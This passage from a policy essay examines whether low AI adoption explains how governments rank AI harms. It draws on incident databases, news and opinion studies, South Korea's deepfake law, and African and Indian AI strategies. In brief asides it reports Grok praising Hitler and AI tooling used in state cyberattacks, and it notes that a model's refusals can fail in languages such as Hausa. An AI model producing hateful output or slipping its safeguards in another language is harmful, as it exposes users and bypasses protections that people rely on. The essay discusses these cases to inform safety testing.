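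Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims become public concerns most easily. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, and screenshots spread within hours. Any role AI played is harder to see in the fake shopping sites that appeared after the American fabric retailer Joann went bankrupt that year. Security experts say AI makes such sites far easier to build, but a shopper who loses money to one cannot tell whether AI was involved.

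The distribution of incidents by country is about what these filters would lead us to expect. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries account for 60% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another public database. Most AIID incidents involve systems built by American companies, and the main sources are American and European newspapers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Google's owner, Alphabet. People in other countries also use American chatbots, so counting incidents by developer doesn't show where the victims live.

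Language makes the problem worse. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AIID's reports come almost entirely from English-language media, and people submit only a small fraction of the incidents that the press covers. A Swahili radio story about a cloned voice would reach the database only if a listener knew the database existed and submitted the case. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents recorded in the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, describes all three as relying mainly on English-language reporting, even though the OECD's software is multilingual.

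The exposure explanation predicts few incidents in low-adoption countries, but a database that overlooks poorer countries would show the same pattern even if harm were equally common everywhere. A strong correlation between AI user share and recorded incidents would therefore be weak evidence for the explanation unless the analysis also corrected for the number of journalists, the language of the press and the openness of the courts.

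The databases also miss many of the harms that depend most on how much people use AI. *Safe by Benchmark* warns that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely produce an event that anyone reports. Governments may conceal terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons, so the record of frontier risks is probably incomplete too.

### What newspapers cover

Most people learn about AI harms from the news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos studied which harms the press covers in different countries. They searched a news archive for 41 terms, such as "deepfake" and "ChatGPT", and found about 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only articles from national outlets with a rating for political leaning, and lost most of those to paywalls and dead links, which left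 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

OpenAI's GPT-4o found 16,312 articles that described harm or a risk of harm, and summarized 47,731 effects. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, agreeing almost perfectly, and the model sorted the rest. The researchers identified 12 groups of risks but reported only the six in which the model found at least 70% of the cases that the human coders had found. The table shows the five largest. An article can count towards several groups.

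| Risk group | Examples | Share of articles | Highest region | Lowest region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, fraud, election manipulation | 50.6% | Africa, 55.6% | Middle East, 43.0% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% | Oceania, 38.3% | Asia, 29.5% |
| Cognitive | Mental health, over-reliance, lost creativity | 14.2% | Oceania, 16.4% | Middle East, 11.6% |
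| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, hate speech | 8.3% | Middle East, 15.6% | Asia, 6.2% |
| Existential | Loss of control, human extinction | 7.2% | Europe, 9.0% | Africa, under 6.7% |

Environmental damage, the sixth group, appeared in only 1.9% of articles. Security flaws in AI systems are the risk that American federal documents mention most often, but the study can't show whether the press shares that priority. It left out the group that includes them because the model recognized only about half of that group's cases. The published instructions to the model also mistakenly define existential threats with the text for unequal access and unfairness. This seems to have had little effect, as the model still found 95% of the summaries that the researchers had labelled existential.

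News coverage of AI risks varies less between regions than it would if it reflected domestic use. In every region, societal risks get the most coverage and legal risks the second most. Africa, where few people use AI, has the highest share of articles on societal risks. Allaham and colleagues suspect that shared ideas about what makes news, and perhaps the influence of the technology industry, lead English-language outlets to cover the same stories. Coverage of layoffs in California may therefore make a reader in Nairobi worry about job losses.

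In some places, an outlet's politics seems to matter more than its region in determining which AI risks it covers. In Europe, 52.1% of articles from left-wing outlets covered legal and rights-related risks, compared with 34.3% of all articles. In Oceania, 23.1% of articles from right-wing outlets mentioned existential risks, though the sample includes very few of these outlets.

The sample has few articles from the places that matter most for comparing high and low adoption. American outlets published 43% of the articles and African ones about 4%. Latin America, South Korea and the UAE are missing. The 253 articles from Germany are in English, and few Germans are likely to have read them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a follow-up on six countries, also relied mainly on English-language articles, so it misses much of what Indians and South Africans read in other languages.

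### Where people worry

Public opinion varies between countries far more than news coverage does. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports nationally representative surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries, conducted by telephone, face to face or online between January and April 2025, and of 5,023 Americans in June. Respondents said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The lowest shares were 19% in India and 16% in South Korea (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025).

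Pew's next survey, in 2026, covered 37 countries. More people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them (Lippert et al., 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Concern about AI was especially widespread in high-income countries. Expectations of job losses were also especially common there (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

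The polling firm Ipsos found a similar regional pattern in its 2026 survey of 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Overall, excitement and nervousness were about equally common, and Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) notes that often the same people feel both. Among those under 35, an average of 56% were excited and 52% nervous, according to Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), an edition of the same survey. Ipsos relies mostly on online panels, which in poorer countries tend to reach urban, educated people, so some of the excitement in Asia and Latin America may reflect who was surveyed.

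Gallup's results look more positive than Pew's. In 34 of the 37 countries it polled in 2026, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI, according to the Semafor article *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The two polls don't necessarily contradict each other, because someone can feel positive about AI overall and still be more concerned than excited about its spread into daily life. They also agree about where worry is highest, as *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of it in Western countries.

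Income therefore predicts concern better than most other factors, but there are large exceptions. Brazilians are as worried as Italians. In GlobeScan's polling of Generation Z, people born from the late 1990s to about 2010, 40% of Indians and 40% of Americans were strongly concerned about the dangers of AI, as were 39% in Indonesia and South Africa and 34% in Kenya. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found much less concern among young people in parts of Europe. The 40% for India is far above Pew's 19%, but GlobeScan asked young people how dangerous AI is, whereas Pew asked all adults to weigh concern against excitement. Many young Indians may think AI is dangerous and still look forward to it.

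### Does concern follow use?

The United States and South Korea had almost the same share of AI users in the first half of 2025, but in Pew's surveys from those months, about half of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, three times the South Korean share. Differences in use can't explain a gap of that size. Singapore has the second-highest adoption in the world and is in Southeast Asia, the region Stanford HAI found most optimistic about AI. Pew's 25-country survey included neither Singapore nor the UAE, so it can't show how people feel where adoption is highest.

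American opinion hasn't followed use over time either. Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI was 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 52% again in June 2026. Nearly all the increase came within a year of ChatGPT's release, when only about one American adult in five had tried it. Use has since grown a great deal, but concern has barely changed. Ipsos found that attitudes internationally also shifted suddenly between 2022 and 2023 and have changed little since. This fits the exposure explanation if people react to news of a new technology, but not if worry builds up as more people use it.

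Within countries, people who are more familiar with AI tend to worry less about it. Pew Research Center found more concern among older people, women, people with less education and people who spend less time online. In Greece, 52% of those who go online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those who are online almost constantly. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

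These results may arise because using AI reassures people or because enthusiasts take it up sooner, and a survey at a single point in time can't separate the two explanations. In a survey that Google commissioned, the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 29% to 40% in a year, but only 33% were more excited than concerned. Google reported that use rose by 14 points in India and 23 points in Mexico, and that 69% of people in each country were excited. Google has an obvious interest in the subject, but its figures, like the independent surveys, show that rising use can accompany either excitement or concern.

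People also fear some harms that are far from their own experience. In a 2026 poll by the research firm Public First, the most common fears were lost jobs, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by criminals or other bad actors. Many respondents described AI "taking control", according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Nobody has lived through that, which contradicts the exposure explanation's claim that the public cares only about harms it has seen. Governments may still rank frontier risks low, but they can't justify it by saying voters aren't interested.

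Trust in government complicates the link between public concern and law. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. People who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more trusting. Indians may worry less because they expect officials to deal with the problem. If so, low concern would be weak evidence that people don't want rules.

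In 2026, Gallup is working with Microsoft to survey people in more than 140 countries about their awareness of AI, their use of it and their attitudes toward it (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). Measuring use and concern in the same people would remove much of the guesswork about how the two are related, including in countries where Microsoft has little data of its own.

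### South Korea's deepfake law

South Korea is the clearest case of a harm that led quickly to a law. In late August 2024, journalists and activists revealed that users of the messaging app Telegram were running chat rooms, many for a particular school or university, to swap fake sexual images of women and girls they knew. Automated Telegram accounts turned ordinary photographs that users took from social media into nude pictures within seconds. One channel had more than 220,000 members. Many of the victims and most of the suspects were teenagers.

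President Yoon Suk Yeol called for a thorough investigation within days, and on September 26 the National Assembly changed the law on sexual crimes to ban buying, keeping or watching sexual deepfakes, with penalties of up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (about $23,000). It also raised the maximum sentence for making them from five years to seven, and removed the requirement that prosecutors prove the maker meant to distribute them.

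Publicity affects how many incidents police record. Police recorded 156 deepfake sex crimes in all of 2021 and 297 in the first seven months of 2024. By late September, after about a month of headlines, the 2024 total had passed 800. Some of the new cases were probably recent crimes, but many victims must have come forward because they had learned that the same thing had happened to others and that the police were paying attention.

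The South Korean case includes every step that the exposure explanation requires, from the harm to the reports, the outrage and the vote. But AI adoption had little to do with it, since the scandal came before the country's surge in use. The men and boys making the images needed only a Telegram account and a photograph. The scandal also did not turn the public against AI. Pew's interviews only months later found less concern about AI in South Korea than in any other country surveyed. People were angry about a sex crime, and lawmakers responded to that anger.

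The United States followed a similar course, although its public was much more worried about AI. In May 2025 it adopted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Although the two countries had the same level of AI use and opposite public attitudes toward it, they passed comparable laws within eight months of each other. General concern about AI seems a poor predictor of whether lawmakers will act on a specific harm with identifiable victims.

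South Korea could also move fast because its institutions were ready. A scandal in 2019 and 2020, in which criminals blackmailed women and girls into making sexual videos and sold the videos on Telegram, had already led parliament to ban making sexual deepfakes for distribution. In 2024 lawmakers only had to extend an existing offence, and the police had investigators who knew how such groups worked. The case also supports the capacity explanation.

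A case that people remember because a law followed is a poor basis for generalizing. In China, binding deepfake rules were already in force when fraudsters used fake videos of the actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. In March 2025, Jin called for stronger legal protection, arguing that the rules had not kept up. There is still no list of comparable scandals that includes those after which nothing happened. *From Incidents to Insights* used that kind of comparison to study responses to incidents, and other researchers could do the same for legislation.

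### Harm from abroad

In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue that lower adoption does not make AI's risks to African societies less urgent, and that the risks may be more severe because institutions there have fewer resources. They report that during Kenya's 2022 election, AI-altered audio clips and automated social media accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. Kenyans voted that August, more than three months before ChatGPT came out, so their use of chatbots can't have contributed. The evidence is thin, however, because their account of the election rests on a single BBC article from a month before the vote.

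Ghana's example is better documented but milder, involving written comments rather than deepfakes. OpenAI closed the accounts of a self-described youth organization after finding that it had used ChatGPT to comment on its own social media posts around the 2024 presidential election. Segun and colleagues also describe deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech on social media during Ethiopia's Tigray war. In each of these countries, a few people with a foreign tool, or a few automated accounts, could reach a large audience that had never used AI.

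Governments can also cause AI harms. Ugandan police use face-recognition cameras from the Chinese company Huawei, and said the system had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists fear that the government will use it against its opponents. Microsoft's AI user share doesn't measure government uses like this one.

Cyberattacks that use AI can hit a country where nobody uses AI. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool, which did most of the work, to attack about 30 organizations around the world, including government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. A ministry that uses no chatbots is as exposed to such an attack as one where everybody uses them, and it may be less able to defend itself.

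A defender of the exposure explanation could answer that governments overlook harms from abroad because these are often hard to see. The perpetrators are out of reach, the victims may not speak English, and few people can tell whether AI was involved. If a foreign gang locks a hospital's records, the hospital may never learn whether an AI model wrote the code. Finding out takes forensic experts, whom many poor countries lack. In those countries, whether officials see AI as a danger may depend more on their investigators than on how many citizens use AI.

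## Development first in countries with little AI use

Governments have written a good deal about AI even in countries where few people use it, mostly about what it could do for the economy. The most detailed comparison of these texts is *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a July 2026 essay by Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan on how African governments weigh AI's opportunities against its dangers. Every government in the essay puts access to AI and its benefits first, as the exposure explanation predicts, but only about half say as little about harms as that explanation predicts.

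### Thirteen strategies and 35 speeches

Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African governments and the African Union (AU) issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the AU. They read each document in full and rated it by hand, because they judged that there were too few texts to sort with software and that the texts differed too much in type, length and language.

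They rated the strategies on four dimensions. Tone was enthusiastic if a government treated AI as an opportunity, instrumental if it treated AI as a development tool that needs managing, and cautious if it stressed restraint. Development emphasis measured how strongly a text presented AI as a way to transform the economy and modernize public services. Safety measured how prominent ethics, governance and risk were in the text. Framework depth measured how specific the text was about implementation, monitoring and enforcement.

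Every strategy received the top rating for development emphasis, and all but Mauritania's received the same rating for depth. Otherwise, only the ratings for tone and safety varied. The table's last column gives the safety ratings for speeches and statements, which cover a slightly different set of countries.

| Country | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
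| Morocco | Cautious | High | High |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low |
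| Benin | Instrumental | Low | – |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | – |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | – |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | – |
| Uganda | – | – | Low |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |

Nigeria's government links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wants to make the country an AI hub for Africa. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Morocco's speeches are the only ones that don't put the highest emphasis on development.

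Leaders tend to mention safety less in speeches than their ministries do in writing. Among the nine countries with both ratings, safety is rated lower in the speeches for four and higher only for South Africa. This fits the view that listing a harm in a strategy is easy for a government, but the evidence is limited to 35 texts from eleven sources, or about three per government.

As far as the data allow a comparison, AI use doesn't explain why these countries' strategies rate differently on safety. Zambia's estimated use was higher than the pooled figure for Nigeria, Ghana and Benin, but its strategy rates low, while Nigeria's rates high and Ghana's medium-high. South Africa's use is higher still, and its strategy rates medium.

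Where governments do name harms, they mostly name disinformation, loss of privacy, biased algorithms, cybercrime and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan call these "proximate" risks and contrast them with "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Structural risks overlap only partly with frontier risks, and Iluobe and Selvan don't classify help with biological weapons as either proximate or structural. They conclude that African strategies don't seem to address structural risks at all.

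### Nigeria and Kenya at first hand

That conclusion is too strong for Nigeria. *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (FMCIDE, 2024), an August 2024 draft from the federal communications ministry, sorts 25 AI risks into economic, ethical, societal and technical groups. Alongside job losses, misinformation and privacy, it lists concentration of power, an AI arms race, misaligned goals and "existential risks".

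But the drafters did little with the list. They made a separate table of six risks, drawing on work by the consultancies PwC, KPMG and McKinsey and by the US standards agency, and gave each risk a likelihood, an impact and remedies. The six are a funding shortfall, a lack of skilled workers, ethical concerns, data breaches, slow adoption by companies, and the pace of technological change. The table covers threats to the strategy's own success and includes none of the structural risks. The only risk rated "extreme" was ethical concerns, which the drafters defined as public distrust caused by problems such as bias and privacy violations. The table therefore treats a biased program that refuses a Nigerian a loan mainly as a threat to public trust in AI.

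One footnote in the draft shows the same priorities. It cites "A Race to Extinction", a magazine article about how rivalry between great powers makes AI existentially dangerous, to support the claim that countries with better AI strategies will win.

The government published the final strategy in September 2025. According to the OECD's summary, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), the strategy plans an independent regulator and a national risk management framework that covers the draft's four groups of risks. The summary's numerical targets are for at least 70% of workers aged 16 to 35 to have AI skills and for unemployment to fall by five percentage points. The national AI centre (NCAIR) published a progress report, *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (2026), seven months after the strategy. Its headline achievements include six Nigerian language models, support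 for 45 researchers and startups, and more than 6,000 hours of speech recordings.

Kenya's government gives harms more space. Its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) lists eight "key concerns" of citizens, including lost jobs, misuse of personal data, bias and surveillance. Others are about missing out, such as unequal access to AI, talented people moving abroad, and Kenyans remaining consumers of other countries' products. Elsewhere, the strategy covers deepfakes and automated cyberattacks.

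They also write at length about dependence on foreign technology. They report widespread concern about "data colonialism", in which foreign technology companies extract Kenyans' data for their own benefit, and warn that relying on data centers abroad could expose the country to manipulation and threats to national security. They add that a few foreign suppliers dominate the AI chip market and that export controls could cut off Kenya's supply. Iluobe and Selvan count technological dependence as a structural risk that receives little attention, though they credit Kenya with raising data colonialism and the power of platforms. Their finding of neglect is more convincing for loss of human control than for dependence on foreign companies, which low-adoption governments have good reason to notice.

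Kenya's emphasis on development came from the people consulted as well as from officials. The drafters held interviews, focus groups and town hall meetings, and ran an online survey that drew replies from 17 of the country's 47 counties. Survey respondents put research first and education and training second, ahead of ethical guidelines and regulation. Focus groups warned that too much regulation could stifle small companies, while people at the town halls asked for a welfare system for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Most survey respondents worked in universities, civil society or business, so the survey is weak evidence of what Kenyans who have never used AI think.

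The AU's continental strategy, adopted in July 2024, goes further on safeguards than many national ones. According to the Government of Kenya, it recommends industry codes of conduct, certification bodies for AI systems, testing before use, and national AI councils, and offers a template for countries that have no rules yet. Some researchers suspect that African governments copy the AU. If so, they have copied its emphasis on safety unevenly, since six of the 13 national strategies rate low on safety and the AU's rates medium-high. Part of this is due to timing, because some national documents, such as Rwanda's 2023 policy, are older than the AU's.

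### How far to trust the ratings

Several weaknesses make the essay's individual ratings less reliable than its overall pattern. Iluobe and Selvan don't report whether they rated the texts separately or how often they agreed. They also don't define the boundaries between ratings such as medium-high and high, or list the documents they read, so another researcher couldn't repeat the exercise. The essay's introduction mentions strategies from twelve countries, but the methods section and results table include thirteen.

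Ethiopia's strategy rates medium-high on safety in the table, but the text groups the country with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as concentrating on adoption. The text may reflect Ethiopia's speeches, which rate low on safety. Either way, anyone relating safety ratings to AI use would have to choose between two assessments of Ethiopia.

South Africa's government withdrew its national AI policy after it emerged that the document cited sources that don't exist, according to Buza and Taha's (2026) study of nine African countries, *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*. Iluobe and Selvan don't say which South African document they rated.

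The sample also leaves out most of the continent. The AU has 55 members, and Kenya was the 16th African country to publish a national strategy, by the count in *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* from CIPIT, a research center at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Iluobe and Selvan acknowledge that they studied the governments most engaged with AI, and they suspect that the others pay even less attention to safety. They also left out some speeches because of language, and included only speeches mainly about AI. Many of these are given at launches, where ministers naturally sound hopeful. When Kenya presented its strategy, the minister said the country would be an architect of its digital destiny and not a spectator, according to the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy's *Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*.

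A larger problem for the exposure explanation is the lack of a comparison group. Most governments, including those of rich countries with many AI users, want AI for growth. Most of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded worldwide aim to make the country a leader in AI. A study of African governments alone therefore can't show that low use causes the emphasis on development.

AI strategies also leave out rules found in other laws and regulations. None of the nine countries that Buza and Taha studied has a comprehensive AI law. But Nigeria's 2023 data protection act gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by machines, and its central bank requires independent yearly checks, including for bias, of the AI models that banks use against money laundering. Nigeria has these rules even though few Nigerians use AI, because it already had a bank regulator with powers over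 such systems.

### Is safety a luxury good?

The most common defence of these governments is that safety is a luxury good in the economic sense, something people spend a growing share of their income on as they get richer. On this view, a government short of clinics, schools and electricity is rational to leave uncertain or distant AI risks for later. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has argued more broadly that Africa shouldn't even talk about AI while people lack electricity.

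An example with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose a government has $10 million to spend.

- Clinics avoid $4 of harm for every dollar.
- A unit to fight AI-enabled fraud avoids $7 million of losses with its first $1 million, when it handles the easiest cases, and another $3 million with its second.
- A laboratory that tests advanced AI models costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $2 million on average.

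| Spending | Harm avoided |
|---|---|
| $10 million on clinics | $40 million |
| $9 million on clinics, $1 million on the fraud unit | $43 million |
| $8 million on clinics, $2 million on the fraud unit | $42 million |
| $5 million on clinics, $5 million on the laboratory | $22 million |

With these numbers, the government should pay for a small fraud unit and leave the laboratory to others. In a country ten times richer, the same disaster might destroy $20 billion, so the laboratory would avoid $20 million of harm on average, or $4 per dollar spent. Most people there would already have a clinic, so another one would do less good. The laboratory would then be worth funding, which is consistent with the luxury argument.

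The conclusion for the poorer country changes if governments share the cost. If 20 of them split the $5 million and all benefited equally, each would pay $250,000 for $2 million of protection. That is $8 of protection per dollar, twice what clinics achieve. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk, and nobody knows the real figure for AI risks. If the laboratory lowered the risk by one full point, it would match the clinics even without cost sharing.

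Iluobe and Selvan accept that the luxury argument has some merit but give two reasons why it is incomplete. One is that the harms that matter most to African countries have already begun, including disinformation, abusive surveillance, job losses and growing dependence on foreign technology. This reply supports cheap measures against present harms, such as the first million spent on the fraud unit. It is weaker against the general argument, since a present harm can still do less damage than a lack of clinics. It also doesn't cover frontier risks, which governments are most likely to put off.

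Their other reply is that politics partly creates the trade-off between safety and opportunity. They argue that African leaders talk optimistically about AI and play down its limits, and that large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as priorities. Nigeria's drafting process gives this some support. In the 2024 draft, FMCIDE took four recommendations from a Google report for developing countries and wrote that they would guide Nigeria's strategy. The recommendations include "cloud-first" policies, which make cloud services the preferred option, and "AI-enabling regulation". The final version, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), lists 151 contributors, of whom 22 worked for Google, Meta, Microsoft, Huawei or Amazon. Being listed doesn't prove influence, and the list has far more university researchers. The ministry wanted growth anyway, so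 it might not have written a more cautious strategy without the companies.

A better objection is that these governments are already paying for AI before they have met basic needs. Kenya's strategy requires 152 billion shillings, or about $1.2 billion, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. The hypothetical laboratory would cost about 0.4% of that. Scarcity may explain why a government spends little on AI overall, but not why one that finds money for data centers can't set aside a small part of it for safety. A lack of trained staff or a fear of putting off investors might explain that.

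### What safety means in Africa

Some African researchers object to the usual meaning of "AI safety" as well as to its neglect. Segun and colleagues define the field as addressing significant threats from AI to the security of people and the environment, and consider it as much a social field as a technical one. They keep the International AI Safety Report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, which was written as part of an expert review for governments, but they emphasize disinformation, labor disruption, environmental costs and foreign control of digital infrastructure. They describe American and Chinese companies' investment in African data centers and cloud services as something of a digital land grab, and link it to the continent's colonial history. They worry that influential states will focus on the technical side of safety and overlook effects on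 poorer societies.

Kenyans interviewed by the strategy's drafters similarly asked for a definition of AI safety that fits the Global South. The definition also affects countries' ratings. Iluobe and Selvan's safety rating includes ethics and governance in general, so a strategy can score high without mentioning loss of control. Most of the countries in their table would probably score low on a scale that covered only frontier risks.

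If the definition of AI safety is widened to cover jobs, climate, sovereignty and public health, nearly any government can claim to be working on it, and two governments can both endorse it while meaning different things. Segun and colleagues avoid some of this vagueness by proposing policies that protect the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly AU forum on safety and security. They found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only about a quarter of the states measured.

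The language tests respond to a technical problem. According to Iluobe and Selvan's summary, Ireri and colleagues argue in *Assessing the case for Africa-centric AI safety evaluations* (2026) that safety tests designed elsewhere don't carry over reliably to African settings because of weak infrastructure, limited state capacity and the number of languages. For example, a model might refuse to write a fraudulent message in English but write it in Hausa, and an English-only test would miss this. An attack on a payment system could also do more damage in a country with no good backup. On this view, African governments have a reason to care about severe risks even if their citizens use little AI, and local testing would produce information that American and European laboratories lack.

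### The same order in India

India, where AI use is also well below the rate in rich countries, shows that putting development first isn't limited to Africa. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which its electronics and IT ministry published in November 2025, include "innovation over restraint" among seven guiding principles. The guidelines reject a separate AI law for now, on the ground that existing laws on information technology, data protection and other subjects can deal with many of the harms. They recommend voluntary measures and a national database of AI incidents. They also recommend assessing risks based on evidence of actual harm in India, a policy that closely matches the exposure explanation.

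The Indian drafters nevertheless listed loss of control as a category of risk, alongside malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. They also gave a role to an AI Safety Institute, which India had announced in January 2025, a year before it hosted the international AI summit in New Delhi. India's low rate of AI use can't explain the difference, but capacity or commercial ambition could, since India has far more AI researchers and a far larger software industry than any of the African countries in Iluobe and Selvan's table.

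India has also made binding rules on deepfakes, a harm that people could see. In late 2023 a deepfake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national outcry, and politicians and other film stars complained of similar fakes. The ministry proposed compulsory labels for AI-generated content in October 2025 and brought rules into force the following February. Only a minority of Indians used generative AI, but hundreds of millions used social media, where they could come across the fakes.

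## Institutional capacity to govern AI

India's IT ministry moved quickly on deepfakes partly because it already regulated social media. It added a labelling duty to its existing rules for online platforms, so it needed no new act of parliament or regulator. Under the capacity explanation, governments often prioritize harms they can already regulate, even if other harms do more damage.

### Familiar harms and existing regulators

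Suppose a bank's software refuses loans to people from one district. In a country with a working data-protection authority, a rejected applicant can complain, an officer can demand the bank's records, and the authority can fine the bank if no human reviewed the decisions. The officer needs to know the law well but not how to build or test an AI model.

Nigeria's 2023 data protection act gives the country's regulator power over AI companies because they process personal data, whether or not Nigeria passes an AI law. The act restricts fully automated decisions and requires a parent's or guardian's consent before anyone processes a child's data, and a 2025 directive adds safeguards for children and other vulnerable people, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* (2026).

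Election and consumer agencies can also address some AI harms under existing laws. Singapore put its ban on deepfakes of candidates into its election law, and a consumer agency can treat a cloned voice that sells fake investments as ordinary fraud. Emotional dependence on chatbots has no comparable law or agency to cover it. If institutional capacity matters, governments will take longer to act on this harm than on deepfakes or privacy violations, even in countries with very high AI use.

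Regulators that rely on complaints also need a public that can recognize AI. About two-thirds of South Africans have a very limited understanding of what "AI" means, according to a nationally representative survey of 3,095 people described in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Wider use could help, since people who use AI may be quicker to suspect it elsewhere. Adoption could therefore bring regulators more cases even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

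### What frontier risks require

A government cannot rely on complaints to learn whether a new AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, because people don't complain to regulators about a weapon that hasn't been built. It has to test the model or trust someone else's tests. Testing takes specialists, computing power and usually the developer's cooperation.

Testing whether an AI model could help someone carry out a dangerous task takes specialists that a data-protection authority doesn't have, including microbiologists who can judge whether the model's advice would work and engineers who can draw out abilities it doesn't show at first. In one common test, some volunteers get the model and others get only the internet, and the testers compare how far each group gets on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task.

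Testers need computing power because a model may succeed at a dangerous task only rarely. If it succeeds in one attempt out of 100, testers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Testing 100 such tasks would take 30,000 attempts, some of which might last hours if the model is running as an agent, and testers would have to repeat the work for the next major model.

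Public computing power is unevenly spread across regions. According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, Europe and Central Asia went from three state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in 2018 to 44 in 2025, while South Asia and Latin America had two or three each. These clusters mostly serve research and industry, but a government that owns one can also use it to test AI systems.

Governments can't always buy the access they need to test an AI model. Testers learn most from a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, because criminals may find ways around those safeguards. If a developer keeps its model private, only the developer can supply that version or let testers in before release. A company has good reason to cooperate with a government that could fine it heavily or buy a lot from it. Kenya and Jordan can offer or threaten much less, so they might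 struggle to get access even with excellent staff. However, any government with enough computers can test a model that is available for anyone to download.

Governments can share some of this work. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), which covers technical safeguards and risk management, had an advisory panel with representatives from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. A ministry with no AI specialists can read it for free, though it can't replace testing in local languages. The Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) recommends that developing countries pool resources for evaluating, auditing and certifying AI, with richer countries and with one another. It also recommends long-term public and private funding, since a testing team that loses its grant has to be rebuilt.

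Institutional capacity should matter more for frontier risks than for deepfakes, but it should mainly affect what governments do about those risks, not whether they mention them. Nigeria's drafters, for example, listed "existential risks" in 2024 without being able to test for any of them.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The broadest evidence on how far governments go beyond writing AI policies comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose second edition appeared in July 2026. Its publisher, the Global Center on AI Governance, is a South African think tank that gets much of its money from Canadian and British public funders. Segun, who led the African safety agenda, works there. The Center calls the index a research and advocacy initiative and judges countries by human rights standards, so it doesn't claim to be neutral about what good AI policy looks like.

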